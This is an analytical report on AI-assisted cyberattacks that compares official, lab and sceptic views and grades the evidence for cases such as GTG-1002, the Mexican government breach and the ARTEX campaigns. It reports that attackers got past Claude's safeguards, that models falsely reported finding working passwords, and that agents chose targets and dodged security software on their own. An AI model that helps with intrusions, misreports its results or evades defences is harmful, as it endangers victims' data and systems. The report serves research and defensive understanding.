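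This makes the incident weaker evidence for the agencies' view than its prominence suggests. The Commission did not explain how the attackers got in, so the weakness could have been a forgotten password or something new. Regnier also did not say what the attackers wanted or how much of the work AI did.

### Cheaper attacks reach different victims

A critic could accept what the agencies say about old weaknesses and still object to the word "familiar", because if attacks become cheap enough, criminals will go after organisations they used to ignore.

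The reason is simple arithmetic. An attack is worth trying for money when

*p* × *V* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what success would be worth and *C* is the cost of trying. Say the furniture chain's data is worth $20,000 to an extortionist and a skilled person has a 5% chance of getting it. The expected gain is $1,000. If the attempt takes two weeks of work worth $4,000, the extortionist will look elsewhere. Now say a framework can make the attempt for $50. Even if it is much clumsier than a person and succeeds only 1% of the time, the expected gain is $200, and the chain has become a target. These numbers are invented, but they show that AI could put many more organisations at risk without being better than a human at any part of the attack.

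Elze makes a similar argument about software. Attackers used to prefer flaws in widely used products, because one exploit could work against thousands of targets. Studying an application that only one company used took hours and produced nothing they could use again, so many such applications have never had sustained testing. Elze writes, "Limited attacker attention was never a control," but companies may have depended on it without knowing.

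Persistence has a similar effect. If a company has 200 systems on the internet and one is insecure, an attacker with time to check ten at random has a 5% chance of finding it, while a framework that checks all 200 will find it. The company becomes far easier to break into even though its security has not changed. Even if the NCSC is right that good practice would prevent nearly all of these attacks, the company now has to follow it almost everywhere, which few organisations manage.

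Speed also makes attacks harder to respond to. The FBI reports that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access (administrator-level control) in under three hours. At that speed, attackers at the furniture chain could finish before the IT manager has read the morning's alerts. ARTEX generates a lot of suspicious traffic that could set off alarms, but the FBI warns that defenders have little time to organise a response.

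The three-hour figure may not be typical. The Hacker News gives the same figure for the ConnectWise attacks, which Microsoft attributed to a state-aligned group. Those attackers worked through a supplier that was already connected to its customers. An ordinary criminal without that access might need longer.

The FBI's advice supports the critic to some extent. In December it recommended that organisations let software revoke stolen passwords and isolate affected systems automatically, with staff reviewing the decisions afterwards. It also pointed out that periodic security tests measure resistance only to attacks at a human pace. This goes further than telling people to install updates. Small companies may find it difficult, and even large ones have reason to be careful, since an automatic response can shut down the wrong system. According to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers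 much more than defenders*, Chismon had warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers.

### What basic security can still do

The agencies' best reply is that fixing a weakness in advance protects against an attacker of any speed. Changing a default password stops ten thousand attempts to use it as well as it stops one. In the arithmetic above, good security lowers *p*, and an attacker looking for victims who cost little to attack has little reason to keep spending money on a target where nothing works. Defenders need to react within three hours only if prevention has failed.

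Even then, older defences sometimes work. In the FBI's account of ARTEX activity, attackers inside a network tried to reach the servers that manage its accounts, and security software on the machines blocked them. But the FBI also saw attackers list Windows machines that were not running a particular security product. The product evidently worked well enough that the attackers wanted to avoid it, but they could still target machines without it.

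There is some evidence that most attempts fail. According to The Hacker News, the security firm CrowdStrike found that one China-based group had used ARTEX in a campaign against more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine of them, or under 5%. It is hard to know how much good security explains this low success rate, because the attackers may have lost interest in some targets or never had a realistic way in. The low rate is also less reassuring when attackers can try 200 organisations at once.

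The NCSC says the frameworks are easy to detect because they produce so much traffic, though it warns that future ones might be built for stealth. Elze thinks operators can already make current frameworks quieter by giving up some speed and breadth. If so, the quieter frameworks would lose part of their advantage over a human attacker.

The claim that good practice would prevent nearly all attacks needs some caution for the same reason. It refers to attacks the NCSC has seen, and noisy attacks on obvious weaknesses are the easiest to see. The agency is less likely to hear about a quiet intrusion through an unknown flaw. Such attacks do happen. Google had already identified a criminal using a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. They may well be rare, but a sample of detected attacks can't show how rare they are.

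On balance, the reply is convincing against the claim that AI has made ordinary security useless, but less convincing as reassurance. A well-run bank can respond to faster attacks by fixing things sooner and automating some of its defences. A furniture chain with one IT manager had been relying partly on being too much effort to attack, and better advice doesn't give that manager more time to act on it.

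### What the agencies concede to the first view

The NCSC and the FBI sometimes describe AI as doing more than speeding up attacks. Chismon and two NCSC co-authors wrote in the same post that the underlying tools offer nothing new and that the frameworks all contribute to "an uplift in capability". These statements are compatible, because each tool may be old and available to everyone while the combination lets an attacker do things that would otherwise take more people or knowledge. This is close to Anthropic's argument about labour.

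The FBI went further in November, writing that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets simultaneously. It also said that small groups can now run campaigns in parallel "at a scale previously unavailable to them". The second statement is nearly the same as Anthropic's claim about small groups, without the comparison to states, and it follows fairly directly from how a framework works. The statement about expertise is harder to support from the FBI's examples. The ConnectWise attackers were probably not beginners if Microsoft is right about who they were, and the number of people affected in South Korea doesn't show how skilled the thieves were.

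The NCSC's language also became stronger within a week of its November post. On 1 December, after two AI models had solved a difficult hacking test, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. This doesn't contradict the November post, which described what attackers had actually done, often with cheap open models. The agency had described current attacks as familiar, but it hadn't predicted that later ones would be.

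## The view that the published evidence is too weak to decide

Anthropic and the government agencies draw different conclusions from recent attacks, but both assume that the published accounts are roughly right. Some security researchers are less sure. They argue that AI labs and security firms gain attention and customers from dramatic findings, choose which cases to publish, and rarely release enough detail for others to check their claims.

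Some of these sceptics think AI adds little to a modern attack. The experts cited in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) believe that well-established security measures and policy choices can largely control the risk. Others say only that outsiders cannot yet tell how much AI adds. This last position is easier to defend, because a report with too little evidence to prove that AI did something remarkable cannot rule it out either.

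### The argument over GTG-1002

The dispute became public in November 2025, when Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The report described a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, that used Claude Code to target roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic wrote that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work, inside a framework the group had built. It inferred this share from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, but did not publish the calculation.

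Anthropic also published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints that let defenders check whether the same attacker has been in their own systems. It named no victims and described the attackers' software only by type, such as network scanners and password crackers.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that Anthropic's report contained nothing defenders could act on and that the techniques were off-the-shelf and already detectable, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports two similar reactions. A specialist who writes as djnn listed what a threat report normally includes, such as phishing addresses, file fingerprints and a mapping to ATT&CK, and found none of it.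 Another consultant called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that Dan Tentler, who co-founded the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs.

Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but asked which tasks AI had really accelerated, which ones ordinary software could have done, where the model had made things up, and how often people had to step in. Indicators of compromise would not have answered these questions. A company can use a list of internet addresses to check whether the attacker visited, but an address looks the same whether a person or a model issued the commands.

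Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people "so that open source models are regulated out of existence". LeCun was not neutral, since Meta released open-weight models. The Stack also noted that in 2024 Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, had praised a Claude model's ability to find complex software flaws. The researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model had apparently invented both the flaw in Clinton's example and the fix.

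Anthropic sells AI, and its report ends by urging defenders to use AI. That motive is a reason to check the report's claims, but it doesn't make them false. The company also disclosed unflattering facts that an advertisement would probably have left out. Attackers had persuaded Claude to help them, and Claude had sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery.

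Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, responded to some of the criticism. He told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other organisations that had information-sharing agreements with it, but had not wanted to make them public. He agreed that people had built the framework, and called this the hardest part of the operation. As evidence of a link to China, he cited similarities to known groups, the choice of targets, and the operators' working hours, which were nine to six with weekends off. He said there was further evidence that he could not disclose.

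Private sharing protects the companies that receive the information without telling attackers which of their servers defenders have found, but it does not let independent researchers check the account. Other organisations had published more. A month earlier, the security firm Volexity had released indicators for a suspected Chinese group that it believed was using language models. Volexity warned that no single piece of evidence could prove the use of AI, so it relied on a combination of clues, including the pace of the campaigns and some decisions that made no sense.

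By September 2026 Anthropic had changed its practice and published indicators for five of the six groups in its section on cyber operations: the Russian espionage group, the ShinyHunters affiliates, GTG-50020, the French-speaking hacktivist, and a ring that stole credentials by selling fake access to Claude. The indicators included attackers' internet addresses, domains and Telegram groups. Anthropic gave none for the Changsha group. It also added none for GTG-1002, so the public still cannot check the case that started the argument.

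### PromptLock: a university experiment announced as ransomware

On 27 August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered "the first AI-powered ransomware", which it named PromptLock. The program sent prepared prompts to a freely available language model, which wrote new scripts for searching, copying or encrypting the victim's files. ESET wrote that the software could determine by itself whether to steal or encrypt data.

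ESET had found the code on VirusTotal, a Google service that scans suspicious files. Engineers at New York University had uploaded it there, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. Md Raz, a doctoral candidate, and several colleagues had written the program, which they called Ransomware 3.0, to show that a language model could carry out a complete ransomware attack. There was no sign that it had any victims.

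ESET learned that PromptLock was NYU's work two days after announcing its discovery, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. On 3 September, ESET added a note to its original post, *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025), saying that the university's prototype closely resembled the samples and that this supported its belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept. ESET also said that its "findings remain valid" because the samples were still the first known ransomware of their kind.

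That defence is partly fair. ESET had called PromptLock a proof of concept from the start, and nobody showed that the company had misdescribed how the code worked. But when a security firm announces that it has discovered ransomware, most people will assume that criminals have it, and ESET's headline encouraged that assumption.

ESET's underlying mistake was to treat a file on VirusTotal as evidence about criminals. Such a file shows that someone wrote a program, but not who wrote it, why, or whether anyone used it. ESET should have found a victim or some trace of an attacker before announcing a new criminal threat, but it had found neither.

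The correction also spread less widely than news of the discovery. In November 2025 the Google Threat Intelligence Group still listed PromptLock in a table of malware with new AI capabilities, without mentioning the university. It labelled the program "experimental", though, and used a separate label for programs it had seen in real operations. ESET's headline would have misled fewer people if it had made the same distinction.

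PromptLock is still useful evidence that a small team of academics could build ransomware around a language model.

### The MIT Sloan paper: how every attack became an AI attack

After ESET's mistake about where a real program came from, the second failure was a statistic that had almost no support. In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues wrote in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI was driving 80% of ransomware attacks. Two of the four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a security company.

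The exact figure was 80.83%, or 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks. The paper's count covers every attack by eight ransomware gangs believed to use AI. The gangs' totals, from 815 for LockBit, 548 for RansomHub and 314 for Akira down to 74 for Funksec, add up to exactly 2,272. The count was not based on an examination of each attack for AI use, so it includes any attacks these gangs made without AI.

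The other number, 2,811, appears to be wrong as well. A later table in the paper gives yearly totals for ten "AI associated" gangs, the original eight plus Play, with 340 attacks in 2024, and Medusa, with 199. Together, the ten gangs' attacks in 2024 come to exactly 2,811:

2,272 ÷ (2,272 + 340 + 199) = 2,272 ÷ 2,811 ≈ 80.83%

The paper therefore seems to have divided the attacks of eight gangs by the attacks of ten, and it had linked all ten gangs to AI. If so, the result does not measure the share of the world's ransomware attacks that use AI. If the paper had included Play and Medusa in the first list, the same method would have produced 100%.

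The evidence that the gangs used AI was also poor. Siegel and colleagues described the 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks as AI-powered, apparently because the malware spread by itself. Beaumont, who monitors many of the gangs, wrote that the paper described almost every major gang as using AI "without any evidence". Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry outbreak, said he had burst out laughing at the paper's title, according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*.

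By then the figure had spread. MIT Sloan had published a blog post titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence". In September, Sivesind (2025) told security professionals in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the statistic came from comprehensive, real-world data. The incident counts may well have been real, but the use of AI in those incidents was assumed.

MIT Sloan removed the paper after the criticism and gave the blog post a more neutral title, as Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* describes. Anyone who added up the eight numbers in the table could have seen how the authors reached their total.

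Beaumont offered better evidence. According to Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, he pointed out that companies that investigate break-ins still find the classic ways in, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. This counts against the claim that AI had transformed how attackers get in, but it doesn't show that they worked without AI. A gang could get in with a stolen password and then have a model write its malware or sort the files.

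Beaumont also wrote that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing", which was too strong. Infosecurity Magazine's *First AI-powered ransomware* notes that Anthropic had already described a criminal who used Claude to develop and distribute several kinds of ransomware. A consistent sceptic could reply that this was another unverified story from a lab, but that would justify doubting that AI ransomware exists rather than flatly denying it.

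### The Mexican government breach: a case with logs

A few months later, Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, obtained the kind of record that Tentler had asked for. While testing new ways to watch hackers online, it found an attacker's material exposed on the internet, including long conversations with Claude about breaking into Mexican government systems. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reported the discovery in February, and Gambit published a technical report on 10 April.

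The record of one case is unusually detailed. According to the security company Check Point, a single operator broke into nine government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) counts 1,088 prompts from the attacker, which led the AI to run 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. Gambit put the stolen data at 150 gigabytes, including tax, voter and civil registry records.

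The logs include the refusals and failures, so readers can use them to answer some of the questions that Easterly had asked about GTG-1002. Claude at first objected that a legitimate security tester would have no reason to hide what they had done. The attacker later got past its safeguards, though Claude still refused some requests. At the water utility in Monterrey, Claude identified a server that might give access to the industrial control systems and tried many passwords on it, but none worked.

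Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, to help analyse that part of the attack. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 recovered files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Claude wrote all 17,000 lines of one script, using publicly documented techniques. Dragos concluded that AI had cut days or weeks of tool-building to hours without giving the attacker any new ability against industrial systems.

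Anthropic, whose model did most of the work in the attack, investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts, which gives the findings some confirmation. OpenAI said the attacker had tried to misuse its models and that they had refused, but Dragos found that the models had processed the collected data and written structured reports in Spanish. These accounts could both be accurate if the models refused openly hostile requests but accepted ones that looked like ordinary data analysis. Without the recovered files, outsiders would have had only OpenAI's statement about how its models responded.

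The case is open to dispute. Gambit announced its findings on the same day as $61 million in funding, so it had as much to gain from publicity as any AI lab. It also invited Dragos into the investigation, so Dragos's second opinion is not fully independent. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had entered its systems. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, and Gambit did not know what, if anything, the attacker had done with the data.

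The most quoted number is Gambit's count of "195 million identities" among the stolen tax records, as quoted in Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the count presumably includes companies, people who have died, or duplicates.

Much of what is known about attackers' use of AI comes from their own carelessness. Check Point Research writes that every operation in its digest came to light through attackers' mistakes or an AI company's monitoring, and none through the victims' own defences. Anthropic's study of 832 accounts has a similar bias, since it covers only accounts that the company caught. A more careful attacker with a private model may leave no evidence of AI at all. This weakens the sceptics' case too, because a shortage of proven cases doesn't show that few attackers use AI.

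### Grading the evidence

The table runs roughly from the weakest type of evidence to the strongest, although each type is better at answering some questions than others.

| Type of evidence | What an outsider can check | What usually remains unknown | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | Whether the original source supports it | Almost everything else | "80 percent of ransomware attacks" |
| Lab narrative | Whether it is consistent and fits other accounts | What the lab left out and how it made its estimates | GTG-1002 |
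| Shared indicators | Whether the attacker reached a particular network | What AI contributed | Anthropic's lists from September 2026 |
| Recovered logs | What the attacker asked for and what the model did | Who the attacker was and how typical the case is | The Mexican breach |
| Court record | Evidence that the defence had a chance to challenge | AI's role, if the charges do not depend on it | None for GTG-1002 or the Mexican breach |

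News coverage can misstate a finding even when the source is careful. Anthropic wrote that GTG-1002 had targeted roughly 30 organisations and broken into a handful of them. CyberScoop described a campaign to "breach at least 30 different organizations", although the rest of its article was fairly sceptical.

The problem persisted into the autumn of 2026. Lawson (2026), in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, accused influential commentators of conflation and deliberate ambiguity. His example was a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus about US banks "taking hits from AI agents". The post combined a report that more agents were accessing bank accounts with news of attacks in Japan that the government thought might involve AI. These are different kinds of event, because an agent that logs in to a bank account may belong to the customer rather than a thief.

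An AI lab's account of an attack deserves more weight than a headline, because the lab has seen its own records and will lose credibility if it turns out to be wrong. Readers still have to trust the lab's choice of what to report and its calculations. SC Media notes that disclosures of major incidents often come with technical indicators, outside validation and statements from government agencies, and that this can take time. The absence of all three therefore proves little in the first week but is more troubling after a year.

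A report can contain excellent technical indicators of an attack but only weak evidence that the attackers used AI. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published domains and certificate fingerprints that defenders can check from a 2026 campaign against a Mexican transport organisation and other targets. As evidence that the attackers used AI, Unit 42 cited a chat interface on the attackers' server and a series of numbered scripts that the attackers kept correcting. The interface is good evidence that they used a language model for something. The scripts are much weaker evidence, since programmers also fix their mistakes by trial and error without AI.

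A court record would add a named defendant and defence lawyers with good reason to challenge the evidence. But even a conviction might reveal little about AI, because prosecutors have to prove that the defendant broke in and may not need to prove how much of the work a model did.

By these standards, the sceptics were right to withhold judgement on much of the GTG-1002 report. The Mexican logs have since provided strong evidence that an attacker can use commercial AI to do much of the technical work of a real intrusion. But they cannot show how many other attackers do this, or how much this attacker would have achieved without AI.

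### Where the three views disagree

- Autonomy: Anthropic reports that software now runs large parts of some attacks by itself, while sceptics ask how much human preparation and checking its percentages leave out.
- Skill: Anthropic and the FBI think AI lets people carry out attacks they could not have managed before, but many of the documented attackers may already have been competent.
- Fraud: AI clearly makes deceptive messages cheaper to produce, and the dispute is over whether it also makes victims more likely to pay.
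- Numbers: The agencies report a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, whereas sceptics doubt that anyone can count them reliably or measure the harm that AI adds.
- Attribution: If Anthropic is right that sophistication no longer points to a state, investigators need other ways to establish who was behind an attack and which AI they used.
- Forecasts: Anthropic expects more attackers to run sophisticated operations, the agencies mostly expect faster and more frequent attacks, and sceptics want to know how well earlier predictions turned out.

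## How much of an attack the software ran by itself

Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in GTG-1002 is the best-known figure for how much of an attack software has run. It is easy to misread as a measure of autonomy, which is the share of decisions and actions that software takes without a person choosing or approving them.

Suppose an agent runs 900 of the 1,000 commands in an attack on the furniture chain, and the two extortionists type the rest. The agent has taken 90% of the actions, but if the extortionists chose the company, approved the use of each stolen password and set the ransom, they made the decisions that mattered most to the victim.

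Five questions make it easier to compare cases:

1. Who chose the target?
2. Who planned the steps?
3. Who carried them out?
4. Who dealt with failures, such as a password that did not work?
5. Who decided what to do with the proceeds, meaning the stolen data, access or money?

People can also make a decision in advance. If the extortionists instruct the agent to copy only customer records, they have already decided that it should leave the payroll files alone. People hand over a decision only when their instructions leave it open and the software makes it.

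### From conversation to unattended operation

The cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 vary widely in how much the AI did by itself. In the least autonomous cases, attackers used Claude like an engineering assistant to help them write malware, phishing kits and surveillance tools. In others, Claude ran commands on victims' networks and copied data, while a person made each decision about targets. In the most autonomous cases, teams of agents studied, broke into and stole from several victims at once, for hours or days, with little supervision. Anthropic puts the ShinyHunters affiliates, GTG-50020 and the French-speaking hacktivist in this last group.

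A single operation can fall at more than one point on this range. Anthropic uses the Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, as its example of people making each targeting decision, but the group also ran scheduled jobs that renewed its stolen access and copied victims' cloud storage without anyone present. When agents rebuilt the group's malware to avoid detection, the operators stepped in mainly to improve the written instructions.

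Most attackers in an earlier set of Anthropic's data used AI for preparation. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that 560 had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54, or 6.5%, had used it to move through a victim's network. These figures suggest that operations like GTG-1002 were unusual, at least until the spring of 2026, but they do not measure autonomy directly, since a person moving through a network can ask for help one command at a time.

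The first of Anthropic's two caveats about its range is that people kept the decisions that mattered most to them, such as which targets to choose and how to make money from the results.

Second, a more autonomous attack is not necessarily more harmful. The Changsha group ran thirteen agents on a schedule, without supervision, to collect material that included public US military and government web pages, but most of that material was already public. GTG-20006's operators chose each target themselves, yet the group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Autonomy can still increase harm indirectly, because attackers can run more attacks when each one costs less.

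### GTG-1002: a few approvals and many commands

The group behind GTG-1002 connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source security testing tools so that Claude could run them, read the results and choose what to run next. The roughly 30 targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025).

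Human operators chose those targets. Claude then mapped the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, tested ways in, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. Anthropic reported that the operators had to approve the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of data to take. It estimated that each campaign had perhaps four to six such decision points.

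The 80 to 90% figure covers only tactical work, but *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, applies it to "the operation". The difference matters because half a dozen approvals would be a tiny share of thousands of requests, yet the operators could have stopped the attack at any of them.

The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it falsely reported finding working passwords and making important discoveries. Anthropic described this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

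Such errors add up over a long attack. If an agent reports each step correctly 95% of the time and an attack takes ten steps, the chance of getting through without a false report is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

The 95% figure is invented, but it shows why attackers need a way to catch mistakes. Software can catch some of them. GTG-50020 later used a workflow that retested whatever its agents reported finding and kept only the access that worked. This kind of check would have caught Claude's false passwords, but probably not its tendency to treat public information as important.

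Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, even though it used 30 techniques and dozens of medium-risk actors each used about as many. They attributed the higher score to how the group's agent linked one stage of the attack to the next. The score does not independently support the 80 to 90% estimate, because both come from the same company and concern the same activity.

### The six-hour campaign

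The criminal whose six-hour campaign Google described in September 2026 left more of the technical work to agents. In the spring, agents following the attacker's written playbooks scanned other organisations for weaknesses and stole their passwords and keys. They also fixed errors as they arose and changed internet addresses, according to CyberInsider. The agents ran on cloud servers that the attacker had taken over, so their traffic appeared to come from a legitimate organisation.

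Google's six hours apparently did not include the original break-in to those servers, which the attacker needed before the agents could start.

According to CyberInsider, the agents worked "without requiring continuous human input". This doesn't rule out occasional human involvement. The attacker could have checked on them every half hour and changed the instructions if they were making no progress. The playbooks also set part of the plan in advance, and the more detailed they were, the less the agents had to decide.

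It is unclear what the attacker did with the stolen credentials. Google found another server with a dashboard that could organise and test more than 23,800 stolen secrets, so attackers do use software to sort what they take. Deciding whether to sell the working passwords, use them or demand money from their owners is a separate step.

In September, Google said it had not seen attackers run a complete, autonomous process that both discovered and exploited a zero-day against real targets.

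### Was exploit_agent "the first fully automated AI cyberattack"?

Ten weeks later, on 16 November, the Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that agentic activity had crossed "a significant threshold". Its main example was exploit_agent, a system that Russian-speaking attackers had apparently built or operated. CyberScoop called the operation "the first fully automated AI cyberattack" in its headline.

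When a software maker releases a security update for a widely used web application, the exploit_agent system compares the code before and after the update to work out what flaw was fixed. It then writes an exploit and runs it against sites that have not installed the update. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) reports that exploit_agent could launch the attack without asking for approval or further instructions.

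*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes more automation than the Google passage it quotes. Otto wrote that no person was involved "at any stage of the intrusion". Google wrote that attackers had used AI tools to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation" for the first time. Kelli Vanderlee, a Google analyst, told Information Age that this was the first case her team had identified of an attacker automating three steps: finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to gain access.

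Those three steps end when the attackers first gain access. Investigators also found scripts for exploring a network, guessing passwords and installing web shells, which are small programs that let an attacker control a server remotely. One script deleted the web shells of rival attackers. The scripts show that the attackers were prepared to do these things after getting in, but not that an agent ran the scripts without help.

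Google's November finding is also consistent with what the company said in September. A flaw that the maker has already fixed is not a zero-day, and it is easier for the software to find than an unknown flaw because the fix gives a strong hint about where to look.

A person probably still decided roughly whom to attack. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education, which Information Age took as a sign of deliberate targeting. That is the most natural reading, although attacks on a web application popular in France might produce a similar pattern. Someone also had to set the system up. Its configuration file contained a note in Russian on where to enter the API keys for "auto-exploitation".

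Google's "without a human in the loop" and Anthropic's statement, two months earlier, that people stayed in the loop by setting targets can both be true. An operator can choose a group of websites and be asleep when the software breaks into one of them days later. The break-in is then fully automated, but the campaign still involves a person because someone chose the targets.

The reports do not establish how reliable exploit_agent was. Vanderlee said it had gained access to organisations, so it worked at least some of the time. But AI-written exploits often fail. After the makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written many of them. Attackers using an automated system can accept a high failure rate if each attempt costs very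 little, which may be why they did not need a person to check every exploit.

### Vapor Panda's ARTEX campaign

The operators' actions are better documented in the ARTEX campaign against more than 200 organisations. CrowdStrike attributed the campaign to Vapor Panda, a group linked to the Chinese state, so it is included here as a comparison with criminals who have used the same framework. Red Code's *Chinese hackers use ARTEX AI in automated attacks against 200 orgs* (2026) summarises CrowdStrike's account.

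The operators gave the ARTEX framework instructions in Chinese and intervened mainly when it needed a higher-level decision. Its agents explored networks, exploited weaknesses, looked for passwords and moved between machines. When one route failed, the agents chose another. The operators had limited those choices in advance by telling ARTEX to avoid Windows machines that ran CrowdStrike's security software.

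In one intrusion, the agents processed more than 1.4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of input. That is roughly a billion words, which would take a person about eight years to read without a break. The total overstates how much the agents learned, because an agent rereads much of the same material at each step. Still, the operators could not have read everything the agents read, and must have relied on summaries or results.

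Security researchers who looked inside ARTEX's control panels saw the same division of work. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) found that attackers could set an objective and leave agents to find and exploit weaknesses, often with very little human involvement. Control panels are useful evidence because they can show what a person asked for as well as what the software did. Only four months earlier, a Check Point executive had said that the attacks known at the time were not yet fully autonomous hacking (Defense One, 2026).

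The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, which helps organisations fix security flaws, blamed ARTEX for a separate breach of its own systems in September. Red Code reports that the agent combined two zero-days to go from first access to full control of a server in about 12 minutes, which suggests that a person might have little time to intervene. If ARTEX discovered those flaws itself, the case would show more autonomy than exploit_agent. But Red Code does not report who found them, and the attackers may have supplied them.

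### The four cases compared

| Decision | GTG-1002 | Six-hour campaign | exploit_agent | Vapor Panda's ARTEX campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | People | Not reported | Not reported, but probably people set the range | Not reported, but probably people |
| Planning the steps | Claude, with people approving the main stages | A chatbot and agents, following prepared instructions | Software, in a sequence its builders had designed | Agents, with people making higher-level decisions |
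| Carrying them out | Mostly Claude | Agents | Software, at least up to first access | Mostly agents |
| Dealing with failures | People had to check Claude's results | Agents fixed errors during the scans | Not reported | Agents tried other routes |
| Using the proceeds | People approved which data to take; later use not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The bottom row has gaps because a security firm can watch commands run on a server but rarely learns who bought the stolen data or read the stolen mail. The table therefore cannot show that people made those decisions in every case. The main evidence that they usually did is Anthropic's general statement about the attackers it observed.

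### Malware that queries a model

Malware that queries a language model while running can produce different code on different machines, which can make it harder for antivirus software to recognise.

Some of these programs have appeared in real attacks. PROMPTSTEAL, which was used against Ukraine, used a model to generate commands for collecting information about the computer and copying documents. QUIETVAULT, which Google also listed as seen in real operations, stole software developers' access tokens and then used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more secrets.

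Other programs were experiments, including New York University's PromptLock. The unfinished PROMPTFLUX could use Gemini to rewrite its own code to avoid detection. HONESTCUE, which Google described in February 2026, was a test of having Gemini write the code that would download and run a second piece of malware. In November 2025 the Google Threat Intelligence Group called this class of malware "still nascent" but considered it a significant step towards more autonomous malware.

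These programs are less autonomous than they may sound. PROMPTSTEAL's developer wrote the request to the model in advance, so a person had decided what the malware should look for, and the model supplied the commands. Because the malware relies on an outside model, the model's provider can also cut off its instructions by blocking the API key.

### Which decisions attackers have handed over

There is strong evidence that attackers now let software carry out the steps of an attack and handle routine failures. They also let it do much of the planning, though usually within limits they set. They sometimes let it pick individual targets, but there is very little evidence that they let it decide what to do with the proceeds.

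Carrying out the steps is the least new of these. WannaCry spread by itself in 2017 without a language model. However, it repeated the same attack on every machine it could reach and had no way to come up with another if that one failed.

The change is clearer in how attacks deal with failures, and a recent break-in at an internet provider is one of the best examples. Microsoft found that the attacker had used CyberStrikeAI, one of the frameworks in CISA's alert. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) reports that the operation was querying subscriber records within seven minutes of the first command that Microsoft recovered, and had put web shells on three more servers within 13 minutes. When the network blocked its direct connections to the outside, it set up another of the victim's servers to relay the traffic. When a probe failed, it changed the probe's settings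 and tried again.

Microsoft's timings exclude any preparation before the first recorded command, and a person may have guided the operation as a whole. But it is unlikely that anyone approved each correction at that speed. Several kinds of work were also happening at once, which one person would have struggled to manage by hand.

The best evidence about planning and targeting comes from the records of a Chinese-speaking attacker in Zhuhai who worked with an agent based on a DeepSeek model. Unit 42 obtained the records after the agent exposed them by mistake. When told to start a file server, the agent shared the attacker's entire home directory, including passwords and logs.

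In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent received an initial task, and Unit 42 recovered no further instructions from the operator. The agent found 84 installations of one program and identified a vulnerable version, but could not break in because of how the owner had configured it. It judged the program a poor target, surveyed ten types of software and switched to a more popular one with about 25,000 installations in China. It sampled about 100 of these, checked the versions of roughly 40 and found three that were vulnerable. It could not break into those either, because the exploit needed a web form that anyone could use without logging in.

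The agent had planned an attack, abandoned it and chosen new targets, apparently without help. Unit 42 concluded that such autonomous attacks were workable and that this one had narrowly failed, because less careful owners would have been vulnerable. That conclusion is reasonable, but the agent also chose its attacks poorly, twice pursuing a flaw before checking whether the conditions for exploiting it were common.

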